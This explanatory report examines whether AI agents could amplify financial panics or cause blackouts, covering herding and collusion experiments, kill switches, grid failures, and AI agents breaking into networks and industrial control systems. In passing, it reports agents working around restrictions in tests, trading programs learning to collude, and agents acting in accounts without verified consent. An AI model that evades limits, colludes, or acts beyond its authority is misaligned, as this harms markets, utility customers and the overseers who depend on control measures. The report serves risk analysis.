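Whether AI agents would make panics worse depends partly on whether they copy each other. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 32 financial professionals in 2009. Each trader receives a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and can see how others have traded. A trader who ignores the hint and follows the others is herding. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, and averaged the results.

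The models followed their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the setup, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored the hint because of what others had done in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did ignore it for that reason, they tended to trade against the crowd.

This is good news about one cause of bubbles, with some qualifications. The models relied too much on their own hints and ignored useful information in other people's trades. When the researchers told them how to maximize profit, as a bank setting up a trading agent probably would, they did follow others when that was profitable, though still reluctantly. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. When a red hint meant the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant it probably was not, they made very few rational decisions.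 The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

A more serious limitation is that the traders in the experiment had separate hints. Suppose 100 traders each have an independent hint that is right 70% of the time. If they all follow their hints, about 70 will trade in the right direction and outweigh the 30 or so who don't. If all 100 instead get their hint from the same model reading the same news, they will still be right 70% of the time, but the other 30% of the time they will all be wrong together. This isn't herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because each trader is following a private hint. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they did not study what happens when many firms rely on the same models.

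Traders can also coordinate without copying. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put simple learning programs into a simulated market. Each program had inside information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much of it to trade. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which earned them higher profits.

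Traders can make more money if they all hold back. In a hypothetical example, two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every thousand shares that either buys raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and makes about $11,100. If they hold back and each buys 2,500, each makes $12,500. The price should rise by $10 to match the share's value. It rises by about $6.70 if they compete, but by only $5 if they hold back.

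Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the programs came to collude. Some learned to punish a rival by trading aggressively after a suspicious price move, which deterred the rival from competing. Others stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, and because they all learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake. The second route matters more for a crisis because it shows how separately trained programs can end up with the same flaw. The collusion makes prices less accurate and other investors poorer, but it would not cause a crash by itself. The programs were also far simpler than the language models that AI agents run on.

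Central banks have begun simulations closer to real markets. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April 2026 that it was testing for herding, and it disputed a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS, a bank owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to put agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers plan to compare these agents with programs that follow fixed rules, and to study what makes the agents behave similarly and whether they amplify stress. The project, which the BIS still listed as ongoing in June, would test the case of shared information that Hansen and Lee left aside.

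### What central banks have seen and what they fear

So far, central banks have seen little trading by AI agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Barr likewise said in November that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. But he reported that banks had already seen agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, and could not verify that the customers had authorized them. This is the clearest sign that agents have reached the financial system from outside, though an unverified agent may well be doing what its owner asked.

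Breeden warned that agents might respond in similar ways to the same trigger and amplify a market fall, especially if their goals have drifted from the original ones. Barr added that traders might rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, so that one flaw or one piece of manipulated information could mislead all of them. A year earlier, in *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) had raised the possibility that trading algorithms could learn to collude or manipulate markets while pursuing profit. Simulations support the mechanism, but neither speech described a case in a real market.

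The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is more worried about how each firm controls its own AI. Its June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposes 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that undoing an agent's unauthorized actions "can be difficult or impossible for humans". The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the consultation also raises the danger of shared models and suppliers. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that borrowing in bond and share markets could amplify a fall in prices (FSB, 2026). He presented AI mainly as a cyber risk.

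By November, the Bank of England's committee had concluded that recent incidents, presumably including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It called for strict access controls and monitoring. It also cited outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as evidence that many firms depend on the same suppliers. It did not report any case of an AI agent moving a market or starting a run.

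In the Federal Reserve's November survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, Reuters reports. The worries Reuters mentions are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. All of these could cause a crisis even if no bank used an AI agent, so the figure is weaker evidence about trading and banking software than it may seem.

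### Which safeguards work within seconds?

Exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. In the United States, falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares have narrower limits. Software triggers these halts, so they can happen as quickly as any agent can act, and the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a very short halt can bring buyers back.

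But a halt doesn't reduce anyone's debts, so the hedge funds in the earlier example would still have to sell when trading resumed. In the largest version of that example, the corrected fall of 6.6% would not reach the first US threshold. Halts can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the limit, the market closed early on two days in the first week, and regulators scrapped the rule. An AI agent that knew the threshold would have the same reason to sell early.

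The protection is also weaker in some markets. Firms trade many bonds, loans and private investments directly with each other, with no central exchange that can halt trading. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, expects AI to bring fast automated trading to some of these markets, where he thinks circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well.

A *kill switch* disconnects a program, or a whole firm, from the market. If a person has to press it, that person must first understand the problem. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes, while the firm lost about $10 million a minute. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders within seconds, even if no one knew what was wrong. US rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million partly because its controls were inadequate. For an AI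 agent, the limit should be in a system that the agent cannot alter, because agents have often worked around restrictions in tests.

Breeden suggests that markets may also need a switch that stops trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. This would be harder to use well. Switching off one broken seller helps, but switching off every firm that uses the same model might also remove the market makers, and λ would jump as it did in 2010. Even when a switch stops the right firm, that firm still holds whatever it has already bought, as Knight did when it was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

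Having a person approve each action would avoid some of these problems, but if each check takes 30 seconds, a million payments need more than 8,000 hours of work. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on human approval for everything agents do. Using AI to monitor AI, the alternative in The Asian Banker's headline, is fast enough, but it would give little protection if the monitor ran on the same model as the agent and shared its blind spots.

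Central banks can stop a panic by lending cash to banks that face withdrawals, with bonds or loans as collateral, so that those banks don't have to sell assets at a loss. Central banks can also buy assets themselves. In September 2022, falling prices for UK government bonds forced British pension funds to sell them, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying the bonds five days after the government budget that had set off the selling, and it stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of them over about two weeks. If software agents had gone through the same cycle in an afternoon, the Bank would have had to decide whether to intervene before it knew who was selling or why.

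Lending can be almost instant, but only if the bank has delivered its collateral in advance. Silicon Valley Bank had delivered far too little, and working through the night to find more did not save it. Regulators could require every bank to deliver enough collateral in advance to cover the deposits that customers might withdraw in a day. This would be expensive, and it would not help an insolvent bank.

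Banks could also slow withdrawals. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese report on the Milan speech, lists the protections Barr asked for, including explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what an agent can do. Requiring customers to confirm each large transfer would restore some of the delay that agents remove. But it would not stop withdrawals by customers who are frightened themselves, as Silicon Valley Bank's were.

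Diamond and Dybvig considered a blunter measure, in which the bank stops paying after a set number of withdrawals. In the earlier example, a bank that stopped after 25 would guarantee $1,450 to each of the 75 people who waited, so none of them would have a reason to run. Software could enforce the limit instantly. But the bank has to know in advance how many people will need their money. If 35 do, ten of them cannot withdraw their savings, and a company among those ten might be unable to pay its staff.

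## How does a software fault become a blackout?

A stock exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes while people work out what went wrong, but a power grid has to keep running. It stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. If they don't, generators speed up or slow down within seconds, and automatic systems start disconnecting equipment to protect it. A software fault can cause a blackout by creating such an imbalance, hiding one from the operators, or disconnecting equipment that the grid needs.

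### Frequency, voltage and relays

The large generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants contain heavy rotors that turn in step across the whole grid. Their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, the number of times a second the current swings back and forth, which is 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use more power than the plants produce, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion, so the rotors slow and the frequency falls. If the plants produce too much, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

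How fast the frequency falls depends on how much energy the rotors hold. Engineers describe this with a number *H*, the time for which the generators could supply their full output from their rotation alone. Take a 50 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds and running generators with a total capacity *S* of 100 GVA (gigavolt-amperes, which here are much the same as gigawatts). Suppose plants supplying Δ*P* = 3 GW suddenly disconnect. The frequency begins to fall at a rate of

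Δ*P* × *f* / (2*HS*) = (3 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 100) ≈ 0.19 Hz a second.

The factor of 2 arises because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing by 1% releases about 2% of the energy. At this rate, the frequency falls to 49 Hz in about five seconds if nothing responds.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) explains that automatic controls normally give the turbines more power within seconds, and slower controls restore the normal frequency over the following minutes. Continental Europe keeps shared reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Solar panels have no rotors, so a grid that relies heavily on them has less time to respond. If *H* were 2 seconds in the example, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in less than three seconds.

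*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. It differs from place to place, so a plant in the north of a country can do little about high voltage in the south. Engineers control voltage through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines can do either, raising the voltage when lightly loaded and lowering it when heavily loaded (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

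A *protective relay* measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a switch if the reading crosses a set limit. This protects equipment that may be slow and expensive to replace. But a disconnected generator no longer supplies the grid, so a grid can collapse even when every relay on it works correctly. If the falling frequency in the example makes relays disconnect another 3 GW of generators, the shortage doubles and the frequency falls about twice as fast.

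### Planning for one failure

Grid operators follow the *N−1 rule*, which requires the grid to keep working normally after losing any single large element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Software checks this every few minutes by simulating the loss of each element in turn. If a simulated loss would overload something, the operators change which plants are running. After a real loss, they have to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

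The rule works well against isolated faults, but not when a shared bug, a solar storm or a saboteur takes out several elements at once, as with the three power lines in the first section. It also fails if the operators don't know they have already lost an element.

If the frequency keeps falling, *automatic load shedding* cuts off some customers to save the supply of the rest. In continental Europe, this starts at 49 Hz, and relays cut off more districts as the frequency drops further. In the example, cutting off 3 GW of demand would stop the fall, but would black out three million homes if each was using one kilowatt. Load shedding doesn't need an operator's approval, so it can work within a fraction of a second. But it protects only against a shortage of power. It cannot repair an overloaded line elsewhere, and it can make high voltage worse.

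### The alarm that failed in 2003

On August 14, 2003, a bug stopped the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators did not know it had stopped, and they "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade", according to the investigators' findings quoted in CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. Under the N−1 rule, the operators should have rearranged the grid after the first loss. But as the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes, they had no working alarm and did not know the lines were out, so they did nothing to contain the outage.

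Power from the lost lines shifted to smaller ones, which began to fail too. Shortly after 4 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Within minutes, the failure spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some people got power back in two hours, while others waited four days.

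The software bug took away the warning that would have given people well over an hour to act, but it did not disconnect any of those lines. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time would probably have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost.

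The bug was only one cause of the blackout. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) notes that the final report mostly faulted FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. A well-trained operator might have noticed the problem from phone calls or other instruments. Still, the case shows that software can help cause a huge blackout even if it cannot operate anything.

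### Spain and Portugal, 2025

People had far less time to react in the blackout of April 28, 2025. It cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal and, briefly, to a small part of France, and affected 55 million people, according to Bialek. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation. The final report came out in March 2026. The table gives the sequence of events in Spanish time, based on ENTSO-E's press briefing on the report, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), as well as Bialek and a paper by Albustami and Taha.

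| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows in Iberia swing back and forth about every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz) |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing (0.21 Hz) develops between Iberia and eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
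| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Operators stopped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but it had less room to rise further.

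Spain's wind and solar plants then made the problem worse. Rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect for a typical setting, in which a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power per MW of output. When output fell by 500 MW, the plants absorbed about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rose.

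The generation in Granada had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power, so its disconnection raised the voltage again. Relays then disconnected other plants to protect them from the high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. The three losses in the table add up to about 2,000 MW, less than the 3,000 MW for which Europe keeps reserves, but reserves of power do not lower the voltage. Load shedding, which cuts off customers, began as designed but could not stop the collapse. Bialek points out that it further reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage again.

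Spain had *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest on by hand. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Conventional power stations should also have controlled the voltage automatically, but some responded less than the rules required.

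Software played a larger part here than in 2003, but most of it was working. The likely exception is the software behind the first swing. The official report traces that swing to a *converter*, the electronics that connect a plant to the grid, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. After that, plant controls followed their fixed proportions and relays followed their settings, although many of those settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. The briefing's list of root causes includes neither a cyberattack nor an AI system.

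"Physics never fails but software can", Bialek warns about grids in which electronics replace spinning machines. The concern is reasonable, but the Iberian blackout is just as much an argument for more automation. Reactors that switched themselves on within a second might have prevented it, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that lack of automation played a role. A faulty program for switching reactors could also cause a blackout. That risk seems worth taking if the program is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, which an AI agent is less likely to be.

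### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators begin with *black-start* plants, often hydroelectric ones, which can start without outside power. They connect each plant to a few lines and customers to form a small working grid, or *island*. Then they enlarge the islands and join them together.

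An island is fragile because it has so little rotating mass. Suppose it has 1 GVA of generators and *H* is again 4 seconds. Reconnecting a town that uses 20 MW would make the frequency initially fall by 0.125 Hz a second. That is two-thirds of the rate caused by losing 3 GW on the large grid, so operators have to reconnect customers in small steps.

Help from a neighbor speeds up restoration. Spain regained a connection to France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and one to Morocco at 13:04. Portugal's only land neighbor, Spain, was also without power. Portugal's two black-start plants started successfully only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts, according to ENTSO-E (2025). According to PAC World, Portugal finished restoring its high-voltage grid at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. Many customers had power sooner.

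Black start can keep a blackout from lasting for days, though it cannot prevent one. It depends on undamaged equipment, working communications and plants that start when operators need them. Digital Substation reports a call for compulsory tests every three years, which seems sensible because two plants that a whole country depended on failed at first.

### When the customers disconnect

For most of the grid's history, engineers worried mainly about losing power stations, but data centers have made a sudden loss of demand a serious problem too. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center demand dropped off the grid in northern Virginia, as much as 1.5 million homes would use at one kilowatt each.

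The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an incident caused by a failed part on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment on the line tried several times to reconnect it, as it should after a brief fault such as a lightning strike. But the part had failed permanently, so every attempt made the voltage dip again. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

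Many of the data centers had software that switched the building to backup power if it counted three dips within a minute, and the building stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW immediately dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected these customers. The losses were spread over about 60 connection points, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so dozens of seemingly separate customers behaved like one. This is called a common-mode failure, and it happened because many buildings shared a rule that was sensible for each of them individually.

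The grid handled the loss easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment. A loss of about the same size followed in February 2025. Then, on July 22, 2026, another 230-kilovolt line failed in northern Virginia, causing data centers to drop about 3,800 MW of load, more than twice as much. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, reported it as the largest such event in its history.

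The 2026 loss came in two waves. The first data centers to disconnect removed 2,970 MW of load, which raised the voltage, and others then disconnected a further 1,099 MW in response. (The two waves add up to slightly more than PJM's overall figure.) This was also a cascade. As in Iberia, equipment disconnected as protection against high voltage, which raised the voltage further. The cascade stopped after the second wave, and PJM brought generation back within its normal limits in nine minutes.

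PJM belongs to a very large grid covering most of eastern North America. On the smaller 100 GVA grid in the earlier example, losing 3,800 MW of demand would initially make the frequency rise by 0.24 Hz a second. Power stations can usually cut their output, but Power Magazine notes that plants already running at their minimum cannot reduce it further. Losing demand could therefore be more dangerous on a mild night, when little power is being used, than on a hot afternoon.

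Regulators have moved more slowly than the data centers. In May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It did so because it had seen demand drop and oscillate within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

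The alert lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, but they are not mandatory and carry no penalties, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains. The data centers themselves are outside NERC's reliability standards.

Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first of them by December 31, 2026. PJM says this first set will not require data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips, and it expects that requirement in 2027. Until then, PJM can ask owners to change their settings, but owners have good reasons to keep settings that protect their expensive computers, and a blackout would mostly hurt other people.

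### Training runs that shake the grid

AI data centers can also disturb the grid while working normally. When a large AI model is being trained, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. Their power use therefore rises and falls in unison, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes. Answering users' questions causes smaller swings because fewer machines work in step. Training campuses now range from 300 MW to a planned 10 GW, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), so even a small percentage swing can match the output of a power station.

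The danger is *resonance*. A grid has natural frequencies at which power tends to swing between regions, and small pushes repeated at one of these frequencies build up into larger swings. In the simplest model, pushing at exactly the natural frequency makes the swings 1/(2ζ) times as large as the shift a steady push of the same strength would cause, where ζ measures *damping*, how quickly a swing dies away by itself. The swings are 10 times as large as that shift if ζ is 0.05, and 50 times as large if ζ is 0.01.

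These effects have appeared on real grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia. The measurements showed an oscillation from data centers at about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, which people first mistook for instability in the grid itself. In another case, backup power equipment in one data center caused a much faster oscillation, at about 14.7 Hz, that lasted around two hours.

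Neither caused a blackout. The 0.40 Hz rhythm is close to the swings in Iberia, at 0.21 and 0.63 Hz, but resonance needs a closer match and weak damping. Batteries could smooth the demand, and developers could change the rhythm. But a routine change to the training software could also move the rhythm closer to a natural frequency of the grid, and the engineer who made it probably wouldn't know. The indirect danger, from the measures used to stop swings, may be larger. In Spain, operators stopped the swings, but their measures raised the voltage and left the grid less able to cope with what followed.

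### Millions of small devices

Home appliances can also change demand all at once, and they are harder to locate than a single data center. In 2018, Soltan and colleagues studied how an attacker could cause such a change by taking control of many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters. In one of their simulations, based on the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1% rise in demand overloaded lines and set off a cascade of failures that cut off 86% of demand.

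A reply published the following year, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, found that this result did not hold generally. It modeled a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and represented the protective equipment in more detail. The simulated attacks could split the grid or trigger load shedding, but the protective equipment withstood many of them and could prevent a total blackout. The disagreement is largely about how close a grid is to its limits and how well its relays respond, so both results could be right for different grids at different times.

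The same thing could happen without an attacker. Suppose a million electric cars are waiting for cheap power, each charger draws 7 kW, and an energy company's software starts them all in the same second. That adds 7 GW of demand, more than twice the loss in the first example. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by only about 12 MW a second, which is slow enough for power stations to match. Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to include a random delay. The delay costs little and works even if the company's software is faulty, as long as the software cannot switch it off.

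### The sabotage near Cologne

The September 2026 sabotage in Germany is good evidence that a large shock need not cause a blackout. On the evening of September 1, an incident near a substation at Rommerskirchen, outside Cologne, took five coal-fired generating units offline, with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) reported that police treated it as deliberate and that Amprion, the grid operator, said customers' supply was unaffected. By September 3, three units were running again, and Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Drei Kraftwerksblöcke laufen wieder* (2026) reported that full operation would resume the following week.

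The loss was twice the size of the three disconnections combined that preceded the Iberian collapse. Germany's grid had strong connections to its neighbors, whose generators could help make up for the lost power. If generators with a total capacity of 300 GVA were running across the connected grid, with *H* still at 4 seconds, an instant loss of 4,200 MW would at first lower the frequency by only about 0.09 Hz a second. Unlike in Spain, the loss did not start a spiral of rising voltage.

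The grid's survival on one evening does not show that it would survive a second attack an hour later, or the same attack during a winter shortage. *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Martin Braun, a grid expert at the research organization Fraunhofer, expects that deliberate attacks could cause long outages in individual regions, but that a long nationwide blackout would be far harder to cause. The events in Cologne and Iberia are consistent with this view. The amount of power a grid initially loses is a poor predictor of what follows, and a program that removes 4,200 MW may do less harm than one that removes 355 MW when the grid is vulnerable.

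### What software controls and what it only advises on

Autonomous software already takes most of the fast actions on a grid, and people make most of the slower decisions. The division varies by country and company, but is roughly as follows.

| Task | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting equipment | Disconnects and reconnects lines and generators in a fraction of a second | Choose the settings in advance |
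| Keeping frequency and voltage steady | Adjusts power stations continuously | Set targets and step in if something looks wrong |
| Load shedding | Cuts off districts at set frequencies | Decide the order in advance |
| Running solar plants and data centers | Follows the owner's settings | Owners choose the settings, which the grid operator may not know |
| Checking the N−1 rule | Simulates failures and lists the dangerous ones | Decide what to change |
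| Alarms and forecasts | Warns of faults and predicts demand | Decide whether to act |
| Switching major lines and reactors | Often only recommends an action | Give the order |

The programs that act fastest are mostly simple ones with fixed rules. A relay may have less than a tenth of a second to respond, while an AI agent usually needs seconds to produce an answer, so there is little reason to have an agent control a relay. Agents are better suited to forecasting, sorting alarms and suggesting what to switch. There is little public evidence of how much of this work utilities have given them, and none of the official accounts of these events attributes a switching decision to an agent.

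The 2003 blackout shows that limiting an agent to advice, though sensible, isn't enough. An agent that sorted alarms and left out the important one could leave operators as badly informed as FirstEnergy's were. Operators might also stop checking the agent's suggestions after it had been right a thousand times. An alarm that bypasses the agent would help with the first problem, but probably not much with the second.

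An agent could also do harm by writing the settings for faster programs. Suppose a utility asks an agent to update the voltage limits on a thousand relays, and it misreads the rule the same way each time. A person approves the file, and nothing happens for months because the voltage stays normal. Then a line fails on a sunny afternoon, the voltage rises, and hundreds of plants disconnect within the same second. The N−1 rule would not cover this, and nobody would have time to correct the file. Spain had many wrong relay settings before April 2025 that AI did not cause, so utilities would benefit from testing their settings against a simulated voltage rise, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

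## Could AI agents break into a power system and do lasting damage?

A utility can set permissions for its own agents, but not for an agent that breaks in from outside. To do lasting damage, an intruding agent would have to complete four steps. It would first have to enter the office network, where staff read email and prepare bills, and then reach the *industrial control system*, the computers that monitor and operate physical equipment such as generators and switches. It would then have to cut power and, finally, destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

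After the third stage, crews can often restore power within hours. The fourth is much worse because the largest transformers are usually custom-built, and utilities that ordered one in 2025 commonly faced a wait of more than two years. There is also less evidence for each successive stage. Criminals enter office networks every day, but there is no public case of anyone causing a blackout by destroying grid equipment through a computer network.

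### What human attackers have managed

The table shows three attacks and one laboratory test. People planned all of them.

| Event | Effect | Duration | How power came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, Idaho, March 2007 | Destroyed a 2.25 MW diesel generator | About three minutes | No customers lost power, but the generator was useless |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours | Crews drove to substations and closed switches by hand |
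| Kyiv, December 2016 | About 200 MW lost, a fifth of the city's night-time demand | A little over an hour | Staff took over manually |
| Poland, December 2025 | Operators lost contact with more than 30 wind and solar farms | No loss of power or heat | Not needed, though staff had to repair control equipment |

The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the computer networks of three electricity distribution companies for at least six months, according to a 2016 analysis by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway for the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They used the companies' own control software to disconnect substations, then damaged equipment the companies needed for remote control. Power was back the same day, but staff still had to operate some switches by hand more than two months later.

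The 2016 attack needed less human work on the night because a program opened the switches at a set time. That program was autonomous software in the sense used here, although it contained no AI.

The attackers struck Poland on December 29, 2025, during severe winter weather. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the official account from Poland's computer emergency team, lists among the targets the wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. Security software stopped the attackers from wiping the plant's computers. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that electricity and heat kept flowing throughout. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

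Eight months later, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant that December. Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct that attack. The public record of such attacks is therefore probably incomplete. The culprit is also disputed. CERT Polska blames a group connected to the FSB, Russia's security service, while *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid* notes that the security companies ESET and Dragos blame Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit that the United States also blames for the two Ukrainian blackouts.

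### Entering the office network

There is strong evidence that AI agents can complete the first stage. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The fictional company does commercial research, and the test doesn't involve electricity despite its name. Both OpenAI models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

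Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most real networks, the network was small and used no cloud services. It had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

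The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these conditions, since 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. But real defenders also miss intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes test break-ins by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The testers gained extensive control of two infrastructure organizations' networks, and only one organization detected and contained the initial intrusion.

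The models still fail against harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels may not be a good measure of difficulty for an AI model.

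Criminals have already used agents to break into companies. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on September 25. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the engine maker Cummins, for about $5,000 in AI fees, or about $4 per website. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026 and found that AI had not run any of them automatically. The two findings are compatible because the hacker's campaign began only days before Orange's count ended.

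Easier entry raises the number of blackouts less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that intruders try 100 utilities. They enter half of the office networks, reach the control system in a fifth of those, cut power in a quarter of those and destroy something large in a tenth of those. That gives 2.5 blackouts and 0.25 cases of lasting damage. If AI made entering the office network certain, both numbers would at most double. If it made getting from there to the control system certain, both would rise fivefold. Most of the best tests cover entry to the office network, which attackers were already good at.

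### Reaching the control system

Utilities usually separate their office and control networks, so someone who has taken over a billing computer cannot directly open a switch on the grid. There is moderate evidence that AI agents can get from one network to the other, most of it from laboratories.

In one laboratory test, the consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack industrial equipment in eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective. Starting from a foothold at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment. That is far less time than defenders had in Ukraine. But Booz Allen introduced a product for misleading AI attackers alongside its results, according to ExecutiveBiz, and a laboratory is more orderly than a utility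 that has been adding equipment for forty years.

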